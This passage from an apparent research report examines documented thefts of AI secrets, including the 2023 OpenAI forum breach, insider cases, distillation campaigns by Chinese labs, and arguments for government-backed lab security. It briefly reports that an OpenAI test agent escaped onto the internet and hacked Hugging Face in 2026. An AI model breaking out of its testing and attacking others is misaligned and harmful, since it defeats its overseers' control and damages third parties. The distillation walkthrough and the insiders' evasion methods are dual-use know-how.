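The employee most closely associated with those fears is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. The Times reported that "after the breach" he sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Other journalists went further and presented the breach as the reason for the memo. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) says the breach "led"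 him to write to the board.

Aschenbrenner gave a different account in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights and key algorithmic secrets from foreign actors. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later, he said, "a major security incident occurred," and he then shared the memo with a couple of board members.

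This version puts the memo before the incident, which is hard to reconcile with the timing of the forum breach. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company had addressed the breach and informed the board "before he [Aschenbrenner] joined the company." Other evidence supports her account. Patel said in the interview that the superalignment team had only just started when Aschenbrenner arrived. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's public promise of computing power for safety research helped to recruit the team. OpenAI made that promise in July 2023, according to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that NDTV (2024) reproduced. Aschenbrenner also said that OpenAI dismissed him just before his "cliff," the date on which an employee's first shares vest, usually a year after joining. He lost his job in spring 2024, so he probably started after the all-hands meeting of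 April 2023.

If so, the incident that prompted him to go to the board was probably a second one, which OpenAI has not publicly described. However, the Times wrote that he had "alluded to the breach" on the podcast, and he may have misremembered the order of events. A note at the end of Patel's transcript withdraws an earlier link to the wrong incident but does not identify the right one. Until the right incident is identified, the memo is evidence of what one employee thought of OpenAI's security in 2023, but weak evidence of what the forum breach revealed.

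*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's shorter reprint of the Times article, omits the end of Bourgeois's statement, which includes her point about the dates. Readers of that version would have had little reason to doubt that the breach prompted the memo.

### Two accounts of a dismissal

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy that he had gone to the board, and that human resources gave him an official warning for it. He said a human resources employee told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

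In spring 2024, a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AI progress, security and whether the government should be involved in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human brain can. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company. OpenAI then searched his files and messages and dismissed him for leaking.

The alleged leak was a document on the safety and security measures that OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner had sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He said that colleagues did this all the time and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he pressed OpenAI to name the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because the company had already announced a four-year plan for superalignment.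 Morris, citing the news site The Information, says the alleged leak was to journalists, which does not match Aschenbrenner's account.

OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he had not at first remembered whom he sent the document to. It further accused him of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. He said the company told him explicitly that the security memo was why he was getting "a firing and not a warning."

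OpenAI did not respond in June when the news site Transformer requested comment for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns the employee had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation." She added that OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides agree that OpenAI gave leaking as its reason, and Aschenbrenner did not claim that he was fired for the memo alone. He said the memo led to a warning, which later made a minor offense grounds for dismissal. Bourgeois denied that his concerns led to his departure, but she did not address the warning. OpenAI may have had no objection to the concerns themselves and punished him for taking them to the board, though that would make her denial rather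 misleading.

His account is detailed, and he gave up nearly $1 million in equity rather than sign the company's exit agreement. But he was hardly a neutral witness, since he was in a dispute with his former employer and was about to become known for an essay series on the same dangers. He also admitted that he had raised security repeatedly and not always diplomatically. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who found the story damning if true, noted in *OpenAI #8* that readers had heard only one side. The text of the warning and a record of the dismissal meeting might settle the matter, but neither appears in the press accounts. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) nonetheless said that OpenAI had "more likely" dismissed him because of the memo.

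The reason for his dismissal has little bearing on whether he was right about security. OpenAI could have treated him unfairly and still had adequate defenses, or had good grounds to dismiss him and still been highly vulnerable to foreign spies.

### How a lone hacker became a story about China

No one quoted in the Times article claimed that China was involved in the breach. China came up in some employees' fears, in Aschenbrenner's memo and in the headline, which warned that China "could" steal OpenAI's secrets too. The Star's version of the headline uses "others" instead of "China", which fits the reported facts just as well.

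The Times called it "not unreasonable" to fear that a hack of an American technology company might have links to China. It cited testimony by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about Chinese hackers who had used Microsoft's systems to attack federal government networks. That is good evidence that Chinese hackers can break into a large technology company, but it is not evidence of who broke into OpenAI. The article then discussed whether OpenAI could refuse to hire people because of their nationality, although nobody had suggested that the hacker worked there.

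GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* summarized the employees' worry that if a private individual could get into OpenAI's systems, so could China. *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, urged policymakers to take the incident seriously. SecurityWeek called the breach "relatively insignificant" but thought it might reveal a lack of preparedness for later, more dangerous systems.

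The argument is sound but limited. On RAND's scale, a lone hacker normally belongs with the attackers that SL1 or SL2 should stop, and a forum that one of them can breach will not withstand an intelligence service. But the forum is the only system that the hacker is known to have entered. The breach is therefore weak evidence about the defenses around the model weights, which the hacker did not reach and may not have tried to reach. It also cannot show that China was trying to get in, so advocates need evidence from other cases to support that claim.

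The Times wrote that there was "not much evidence" that the AI of the day posed a significant risk to national security. Studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found it not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said it would probably not be very harmful if someone else owned her company's latest model, though it might "accelerate something for a bad actor down the road." Meta was giving its designs away, and Chinese companies were already building systems nearly as powerful as the leading American ones.

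This judgment was about the AI of 2024, and the employees who worried about the forum were mostly thinking of later AI. The risk became less hypothetical in July 2026, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, as OpenAI acknowledged. Anyone who steals a model with such abilities gets far more than a better search engine. That strengthens the case for guarding today's models, but it doesn't make the 2023 theft more serious.

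### What officials asked about the breach

The clearest official response came on July 22, 2024, when five members of the US Senate (2024), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman twelve questions about safety, security and the treatment of employees. They cited the Times article twice, including in a footnote to a question about how OpenAI would prevent "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing its models, research or intellectual property, although the breach had no known foreign link. They also asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity. They did not ask what the hacker had taken, how OpenAI knew that he was a private individual or why it had not called the FBI.

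OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on July 31. According to NDTV, he wrote about computing power for safety research, agreements that stop former staff from criticizing the company, and a new safety and security committee. NDTV's report does not mention any answer about the breach. Kwon also told the senators that in March 2024 OpenAI had introduced an "Integrity Line" for staff to raise concerns anonymously, according to a follow-up letter by Warren and Trahan (2024).

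By then Congress was more interested in whether OpenAI's employees could speak freely than in the breach of their forum. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to ask about whistleblower protections and Altman's conflicts of interest. Senator Chuck Grassley separately asked about restrictive nondisclosure agreements, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). No official inquiry into the breach appears to have followed.

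The question of when OpenAI should call the authorities came up again after the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026, members of the US House of Representatives (2026) asked Altman which internal protocols the company uses to decide when to report such an incident to law enforcement, and whether it had followed them.

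## What other thefts of AI secrets are documented, and how many involve a state?

Court records and company statements describe several other thefts and alleged thefts of AI secrets since 2023. No court is known to have found a foreign state responsible for any of them. Most of the suspects are current or former employees, and the only reported conviction is Ding's.

The table below excludes break-ins by outside hackers at AI companies and their suppliers, except for the OpenAI breach, so it cannot show how common such break-ins are.

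| Date | Who acted | Material taken | How it came to light | Legal status | State link alleged? | State link proven? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Linwei Ding, Google engineer | Documents on AI chips and data centers | A tip from outside Google | Convicted of theft, acquitted of economic espionage | Yes, China | No |
| Early 2023 | Unidentified hacker | Details from OpenAI's staff forum | Unnamed sources told the press | No known charges | No | No |
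| 2023 | Two former Google engineers and the husband of one | Allegedly, secrets about phone processors | Google's security systems | Criminal charges, February 2026 | Prosecutors say data went to Iran but name no recipient there | No |
| 2025 | Xuechen Li, xAI engineer | Allegedly, secrets about the chatbot Grok | xAI says he admitted it | Civil claim | No | No |
| 2025 | OpenAI, by hiring xAI staff | Allegedly, source code and other secrets | xAI's own complaint | Civil claim, dismissed June 2026 | No | No |
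| September 2026 | Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI engineer | Allegedly, recordings of executives' meetings | OpenAI staff found the recorder | Criminal charge, trial due January 2027 | Prosecutors cite Saudi contacts | No |
| 2025–26 | Chinese AI companies | Allegedly, answers from American models, used for distillation | The American labs' analysis of their own traffic | Accusations by American labs and US agencies | Mostly against companies, not the Chinese government | No |

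### A recorder behind the television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into a television in a San Francisco conference room that executives used. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan, a Saudi national who joined the company in July 2025, of hiding it there two days earlier. They also allege that he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder, encrypt its memory card and listen live, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Authorities arrested him on October 9, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

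Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with Alfozan on WhatsApp and urged him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom, and that he agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI stock vested. They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and baby used to leave the country the day after his arrest. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his bail in full, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*. The judge found the offer noteworthy and refused bail.

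These contacts are a closer link to a government than any reported from the Ding trial for the months when he was copying files. But they are evidence of recruitment, and the royal may only have wanted a skilled engineer. Prosecutors did not say in their filing whether the royal told Alfozan to plant a recorder or steal anything, according to a CNBC report cited by Cybernews.

Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reports that he has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The trial starts on January 20, 2027, before Judge Chhabria, who acquitted Ding of economic espionage. Prosecutors can win without proving that the conversations contained trade secrets or that anyone in Saudi Arabia was meant to hear them, so even a conviction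 could leave the Saudi connection unresolved.

OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. That is only partly reassuring, because a recorder captures speech, which file-transfer logs would not show. Prosecutors say that people in the room often discussed unpublished research, and that executives met government officials there around the time of the recording. Staff recovered this device within days, but investigators found a similar one in Alfozan's bag and photographs on his phone of at least one other hidden recorder.

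### Photographs opened in Iran

In February 2026 a federal grand jury indicted two sisters who had worked at Google, Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, who worked at another technology company. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges that the sisters sent Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform. Copies later turned up on personal devices and on work devices from their other employers.

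Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. She then allegedly signed a false affidavit saying she had shared nothing confidential outside Google, much as Ding signed a false one that December. Prosecutors say she and Khosravi then photographed hundreds of computer screens over several months, a method that file-transfer monitoring would not detect. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen, which were opened on one of her devices while they were there.

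The department's headline says the defendants transferred data to "Unauthorized Locations, Including Iran," but its announcement names no Iranian official, company or buyer. The only documents it specifically places in Iran came from Khosravi's employer, not from Google. Prosecutors charged the three with theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice, but not with economic espionage.

The Google secrets concern the Tensor processor in the company's Pixel phones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). That processor is different from the tensor processing unit, the AI chip in Ding's files. The case is useful evidence about insiders at a company that also runs a frontier lab, but it counts as a theft of AI secrets only under a broad definition.

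### When a rival hires the engineer

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Li in August 2025, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about Grok to take to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI a month later. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI had not pointed to "any misconduct by OpenAI," only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time.

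xAI's amended complaint fared no better. On June 15 Lin dismissed the case for good, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. xAI had tried to present ordinary interview questions about past projects as an attempt to obtain secrets. If courts accepted that, Lin wrote, employers might face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work," in a passage that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* quotes. OpenAI said that Li had never worked there and that it neither wanted nor held xAI's secrets, according to Konduparty (2026).

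The ruling concerned only OpenAI's conduct, so it does not clear Li, whom xAI is suing separately. But it shows how hard it is for a company to prove that a rival received its secrets through hiring. Companies hire engineers for their experience, some of which may be confidential. A foreign government that wants a lab's methods could exploit the same difficulty by offering the lab's staff good jobs.

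### How distillation works

Most of the accusations of AI theft in 2026 concern distillation, which requires no insider and no break-in. Suppose a company wants its own model (the "student") to get better at repairing software, and an American model (the "teacher") is already good at it. The company might proceed as follows:

1. It gets access to the teacher. Anthropic does not sell access to its model, Claude, in China, so a Chinese company might go through a reseller that runs thousands of accounts under false details.
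2. It sends the teacher 50,000 broken programs and asks for a repair and an explanation of each.
3. It runs the repaired programs, discards those that still fail and keeps perhaps 40,000 good examples.
4. It trains the student on those examples. For each word in an answer, the student estimates how likely every possible next word is, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual word more likely.

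After many such adjustments, the student tends to repair programs it has never seen in much the way the teacher would.

The teacher can also score answers that the student writes, and further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used Claude in this way. DeepSeek also allegedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reasoning is valuable for training because it shows the student how to reach the answer.

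Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power, according to a Reuters investigation published by Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, when developers refine a model for particular tasks. Pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities, takes much more computing power and depends less on a rival's answers.

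### What the American labs reported

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. On February 12, 2026, it wrote to the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions through third-party services that hid where requests came from. It said employees had also written code to collect answers automatically, according to extracts in The News. At about the same time, Google disclosed that someone had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract its reasoning, TechInformed reported.

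Eleven days after OpenAI's letter, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It gave these details:

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought | Anthropic's grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and answers to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Data attached to requests led to specific researchers |
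| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, and computer vision | The same kind of data matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

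Just Security may be right to conclude from the February disclosures that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone," but a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model learned from them. The public evidence about R1 is even weaker. In written testimony to the House committee, Yusuf Mahmood called R1 the product of the first highly publicized distillation attack and noted that DeepSeek's own paper described using external data, but that data may not have included a rival's answers.

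In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet seen. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDEZ reported that it names seven Chinese labs. Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That is about twelve times the February figure, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Moonshot alone allegedly conducted more than 23 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

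Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding some users' questions to its chatbot, Kimi, on to Claude, passing off the answers as its own, and keeping them for training. Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

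One of those requests suggests that the Chinese state did not direct Moonshot's campaign. A user whom Anthropic thought likely to be affiliated with the People's Liberation Army asked Kimi whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally, and the question went to Anthropic. A government directing the campaign would be unlikely to let military surveillance data reach an American company. This is a single anecdote from the accuser, but it fits a company taking shortcuts better than an intelligence operation. The Reuters investigation did find that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers, but distillation is a common technique, and encouraging it is very different from ordering companies to open fraudulent accounts.

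*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on September 30. OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign, active since July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, in International Business Times UK, reports that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot. The article also reports a later claim, from anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train newer models, but notes that no one has independently published server logs, account records or training data that support the accusations.

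The accusers also have their own interests. They compete with the Chinese companies, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for chip export restrictions it already supported. Still, the accusations are specific, and two rival American labs separately traced activity to Moonshot.

A person familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5, Zhipu's next flagship model. The Business Times' version of the report says that they also slowed Moonshot. Such safeguards can delay a developer only if it was relying on distillation. The sourcing is anonymous here too, but this account is probably the best public evidence that distillation mattered to the companies' progress.

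### How the accused companies replied

Few of the companies have answered in detail. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter in February, and neither DeepSeek nor Xiaomi, which is also on Anthropic's list, responded to questions about the September report. Alibaba did not respond when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked for comment on the June accusation, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

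Moonshot has been more forthcoming about one model, its new Kimi K3. After US officials suggested in July that K3 depended on stolen intellectual property, Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that the improvements came from original changes to the model's architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the charge, and that some praised the model's technical innovations. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report.

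Moonshot's reply and Anthropic's accusation could both be largely true. A better architecture can make a model more capable, and a rival's answers can help refine it during post-training. K3 came out in July, at the end of the three months in which Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges. The timing suggests that those exchanges may have contributed to K3, but nobody outside Moonshot can say how much of its performance came from them or from its architecture.

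The Chinese government gave the fullest reply. In September, after several US agencies issued a joint warning about distillation, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called the allegations groundless. The spokesperson argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that calling it an attack is a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

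Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, and labs routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But a lab that distills its own model has the owner's permission. In this argument, the ministry defends the technique but does not address the fraudulent accounts.

### Is distillation theft?

A company that buys a model's answers and trains its own model on them may not have taken anything the law treats as the lab's property. A trade secret has to be secret, and labs sell their models' answers to millions of customers. Under the federal statute on civil trade-secret claims, reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made) is not an improper way to learn a secret. Copyright gives labs little protection either, because American courts require a work to have a human author.

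If the accusations are true, the companies clearly broke a contract. OpenAI's Services Agreement generally forbids customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models. Anthropic's post cited only its terms of service and regional access restrictions, although Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the Chinese labs of violating "corporate law." A lab can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, or sue for damages, though it would struggle to collect them from a company in China. A company that buys transcripts from someone else may never have agreed to the lab's terms. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on Claude transcripts it had bought from data vendors.

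Hidden reasoning is easier to treat as a trade secret, because the labs try to keep it from their customers. The criminal trade-secret statute, § 1832, covers anyone who obtains a secret "by fraud, artifice, or deception." That might describe a company that uses false accounts and misleading prompts to extract a model's reasoning. A defendant could argue that the reasoning was never properly secret if a cleverly worded question was enough to obtain it, and a court would have to decide whether the lab's safeguards were reasonable. The false accounts might also support an ordinary fraud claim, whether or not the reasoning is a trade secret.

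Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. That is right about the technique, but some ways of getting a model's answers may still be unlawful. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a similar distinction in July, when he threatened sanctions over covert campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft." A US official told Reuters that in meetings in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. Both governments seem to accept that some distillation could be theft, but they have not agreed on which kinds.

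### How many cases involve insiders, companies or states

Apart from distillation, the table contains five incidents, counting xAI's two lawsuits as one, and none has a proven state sponsor. Insiders are the suspects in all of them except the 2023 breach at OpenAI. The xAI incident is a dispute between two American companies. Prosecutors have pointed to a foreign country in three incidents, but they charged only Ding with economic espionage, and Chhabria acquitted him of it.

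The distillation cases look different because they rest on accusations by American labs and US agencies, and the suspects are outsiders who used a public service. None includes a proven theft of a trade secret or a proven state sponsor, so adding the 200 million exchanges to a list of thefts would make the problem look much larger than the evidence supports.

Five incidents are too few to show what share of thefts involve a state, and known cases probably overrepresent insiders. Employees are easier to identify and usually live within reach of the FBI. A hacker working for a foreign intelligence service may leave only the address of a rented server, and is unlikely to appear in an American court even if investigators identify him. Most court cases would therefore involve insiders even if foreign hackers stole just as often. Charges may also understate state involvement, because prosecutors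 who suspect a foreign government can use the theft statute, which does not require them to prove its involvement.

Slow disclosure hides more thefts. The public learned of the OpenAI breach about 15 months after the company told its staff. Google cut off Samaneh Ghandali's access in August 2023, and prosecutors announced the charges two and a half years later. After a similar delay, a theft that a lab detected in late 2024 could remain unknown to the public until the spring of 2027. Some thefts will never become public because the victim never notices. RAND's experts thought that most state attacks stay secret, but nobody has published a count for AI companies.

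Companies' incentives also distort the record. Reporting a break-in exposes a lab's own failure, and OpenAI did not publicly disclose the one it suffered in 2023. Labs have more reason to report distillation, because they can blame a competitor and use the report to argue for policies they want. Public evidence therefore probably covers distillation better than successful intrusions, which government-grade security is mainly meant to prevent.

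## How did advocates turn the cases into an argument for government involvement?

Advocates were calling for government involvement before either case became public. In February 2024, a month before Ding's indictment, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) warned that someone could steal the most advanced AI systems from American labs and use them as weapons against the United States. The consultancy Gladstone AI produced this action plan for the US State Department, which did not endorse it.

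Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that American labs were handing China the means to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything). That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

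Two more texts followed in the spring of 2025. A safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Two of Gladstone's authors wrote *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) after interviewing more than 100 specialists, most of them unnamed.

| Text | Incident cited | What the authors want from government |
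|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues, February 2024 | None in the executive summary | An agency to license advanced AI, interim safety rules, a liability law and controls on the supply chain |
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | The Ding case | Security clearances, military-grade protection of data centers, testing by the National Security Agency (NSA) and, eventually, something close to a government project |
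| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, November 2024 | None in the recommendation | Money, long-term contracts and priority on supplies for a national AGI program |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025 | None in the section on information security | Help with vetting staff, intelligence about threats and mandatory security testing |
| Harris and Harris, April 2025 | The Ding case, and a link to a news report on the OpenAI breach | Intelligence about threats, NSA help, faster and better clearances, and preparation for a possible national project |

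Only two of the five cite either case when arguing for stronger security. The Commission alleges in general terms that China has long acquired American technology by legal and illegal means. It mentions corporate espionage in a separate proposal to keep China-based investors off the boards of American technology companies, but its AGI recommendation contains no measures to protect the labs. A journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for that recommendation "threadbare."

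Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the insider threat with a researcher who visits an adversarial country and cannot leave until he tells officials about his company's research. They call this "a concrete instance" but name no person, company or date.

### How the texts describe Ding and the OpenAI breach

Aschenbrenner introduced Ding right after a remark by the FBI director about the scale of Chinese hacking. He wrote that a Chinese national had stolen "key AI code from Google to take back with him to the PRC," and that this was "probably just the tip of the iceberg." The placement makes Ding look like part of a state campaign, though prosecutors had not yet charged him with espionage. "Key AI code" is also an imprecise description of documents about hardware and the software that runs it.

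Aschenbrenner's other use of the case has held up better. In a footnote, he quoted the indictment's account of how Ding avoided detection by pasting material into Apple Notes, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. Trial testimony later supported this account. Aschenbrenner saw Ding's evasion as a warning about every lab, since he thought Google probably had the best security among them.

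But Aschenbrenner also distinguished between two levels of threat. He wrote that private companies could probably resist "more normal" economic espionage if they adopted the habits of secretive hedge funds, but would need government help against an all-out effort by a leading state. The only theft of AI secrets he cites is Ding's, and Ding was an employee looking for a better job and then for investors. His theft was therefore at the lower level, which Aschenbrenner thought companies could probably resist on their own.

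Harris and Harris list the Ding case among Chinese efforts, "some successful," to spy on American cloud companies and AI labs. They write that Ding "siphoned" trade secrets to Chinese firms, but prosecutors later offered no evidence at trial that he had sent the files to anyone. The list also includes a Chinese group's phishing emails to OpenAI staff and the theft of a Microsoft encryption key by state-backed Chinese hackers. Both are better evidence of state interest than the Ding case, although Harris and Harris do not say whether the emails worked. They link to an article about the 2023 OpenAI breach but do not discuss the breach or mention that OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual.

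Testimony in Congress simplified the Ding case further. According to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using 'largest intelligence apparatus in the world'*, a former CIA officer told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a Google engineer had stolen AI secrets for China and then used the technology to build a company. Ding did start a company, but Judge Chhabria found that he had never built a product from the documents. The testimony came before Chhabria acquitted him of stealing them for the Chinese state.

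None of these advocates appears to have publicly revised the argument since the acquittal. Aschenbrenner's footnote needs no change, because the theft convictions stand and the method of copying is not in dispute. But anyone who repeats the claim that Ding stole for China should at least add that a judge found too little evidence to support it.

By 2026 the labs had a newer example, distillation, which Anthropic used to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Those restrictions would also require government action, but they would limit what Chinese companies can do with American technology rather than make the technology harder to steal.

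### The argument in five steps

Although the authors want different things, most of them rely on some version of the same argument:

1. The secrets of frontier labs could decide a contest between states.
2. Rival states want those secrets.
3. Weak attackers have already obtained some of them.
4. Companies cannot stop strong attackers on their own.
5. The state must therefore supply the protection or require it.

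The Ding case and the OpenAI breach are mainly evidence about weak attackers. The other claims need separate evidence, which varies considerably in quality.

### Could stolen secrets decide a contest between states?

Aschenbrenner estimated that American labs would soon have unpublished methods as valuable to whoever held them as having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He guessed that US restrictions on chip exports raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. If he was right, a leak of these methods could outweigh the benefit of the export restrictions several times over.

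He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. A lab with such a model could run many copies to design the next one, so progress might suddenly accelerate. If China stole the weights just before that point, it could do the same, and both countries would have reason to skip safety work to get ahead. He conceded that stealing GPT-4 would not have mattered much.

The argument therefore depends on how soon such a model arrives and how large an advantage it gives. Aschenbrenner thought AGI was plausible by 2027. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast's assumptions needed more scrutiny. The theft of a model has become far more dangerous since then, as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed. But a stolen model can be very dangerous without giving one country a decisive advantage over another that also has advanced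 AI.

Some of Harris and Harris's evidence partly weakens their own case. They say that one expert can tell another about a method worth a tenfold gain in efficiency in a ten-minute conversation, and they cite three simple techniques that DeepSeek used in its V3 model. By their account, however, DeepSeek introduced those techniques itself and then published them. If a Chinese lab can find tenfold gains without stealing them, better security in California will preserve less of a lead. Better security may still be worthwhile, because a rival that combined stolen methods with its own would advance faster than with either alone.

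Some critics reject the idea of a contest between the United States and China. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's essay helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. If the United States treats AI as a weapon and seals off its labs, China has more reason to do the same. This is a serious objection to his remedy, but it does not show that the threat is imaginary, because China could want the labs' secrets regardless of what he wrote.

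### Do rival states want them?

The claim that a state would want these secrets is the easiest to accept, and it does not depend on the Ding case. Tromblay (2025), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, describes a Chinese system of espionage that runs from intelligence agencies to nominally private firms. Mohr testified to the House Judiciary Committee that China was engaged in a coordinated campaign to steal American intellectual property, including AI.

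Harris and Harris also cite reports that DeepSeek took some employees' passports because those employees knew things that might be trade secrets or even state secrets. This hints that Chinese officials consider AI methods worth guarding, and a government that helps guard such knowledge at home probably values similar knowledge held abroad.

The advocates disagree about how far China has gone to get the labs' secrets. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese leadership probably did not yet believe in AGI and was not using its most extreme methods, which gave the labs time to improve their security. Less than a year later, Harris and Harris wrote that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Espionage may have increased, but neither text gives public evidence of an increase.

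Tromblay's description of private firms as part of the system could make Ding's dealings with Rongshu look more sinister. Some private Chinese companies do serve the state, but Chhabria saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties.

### What weak attackers can show about strong ones

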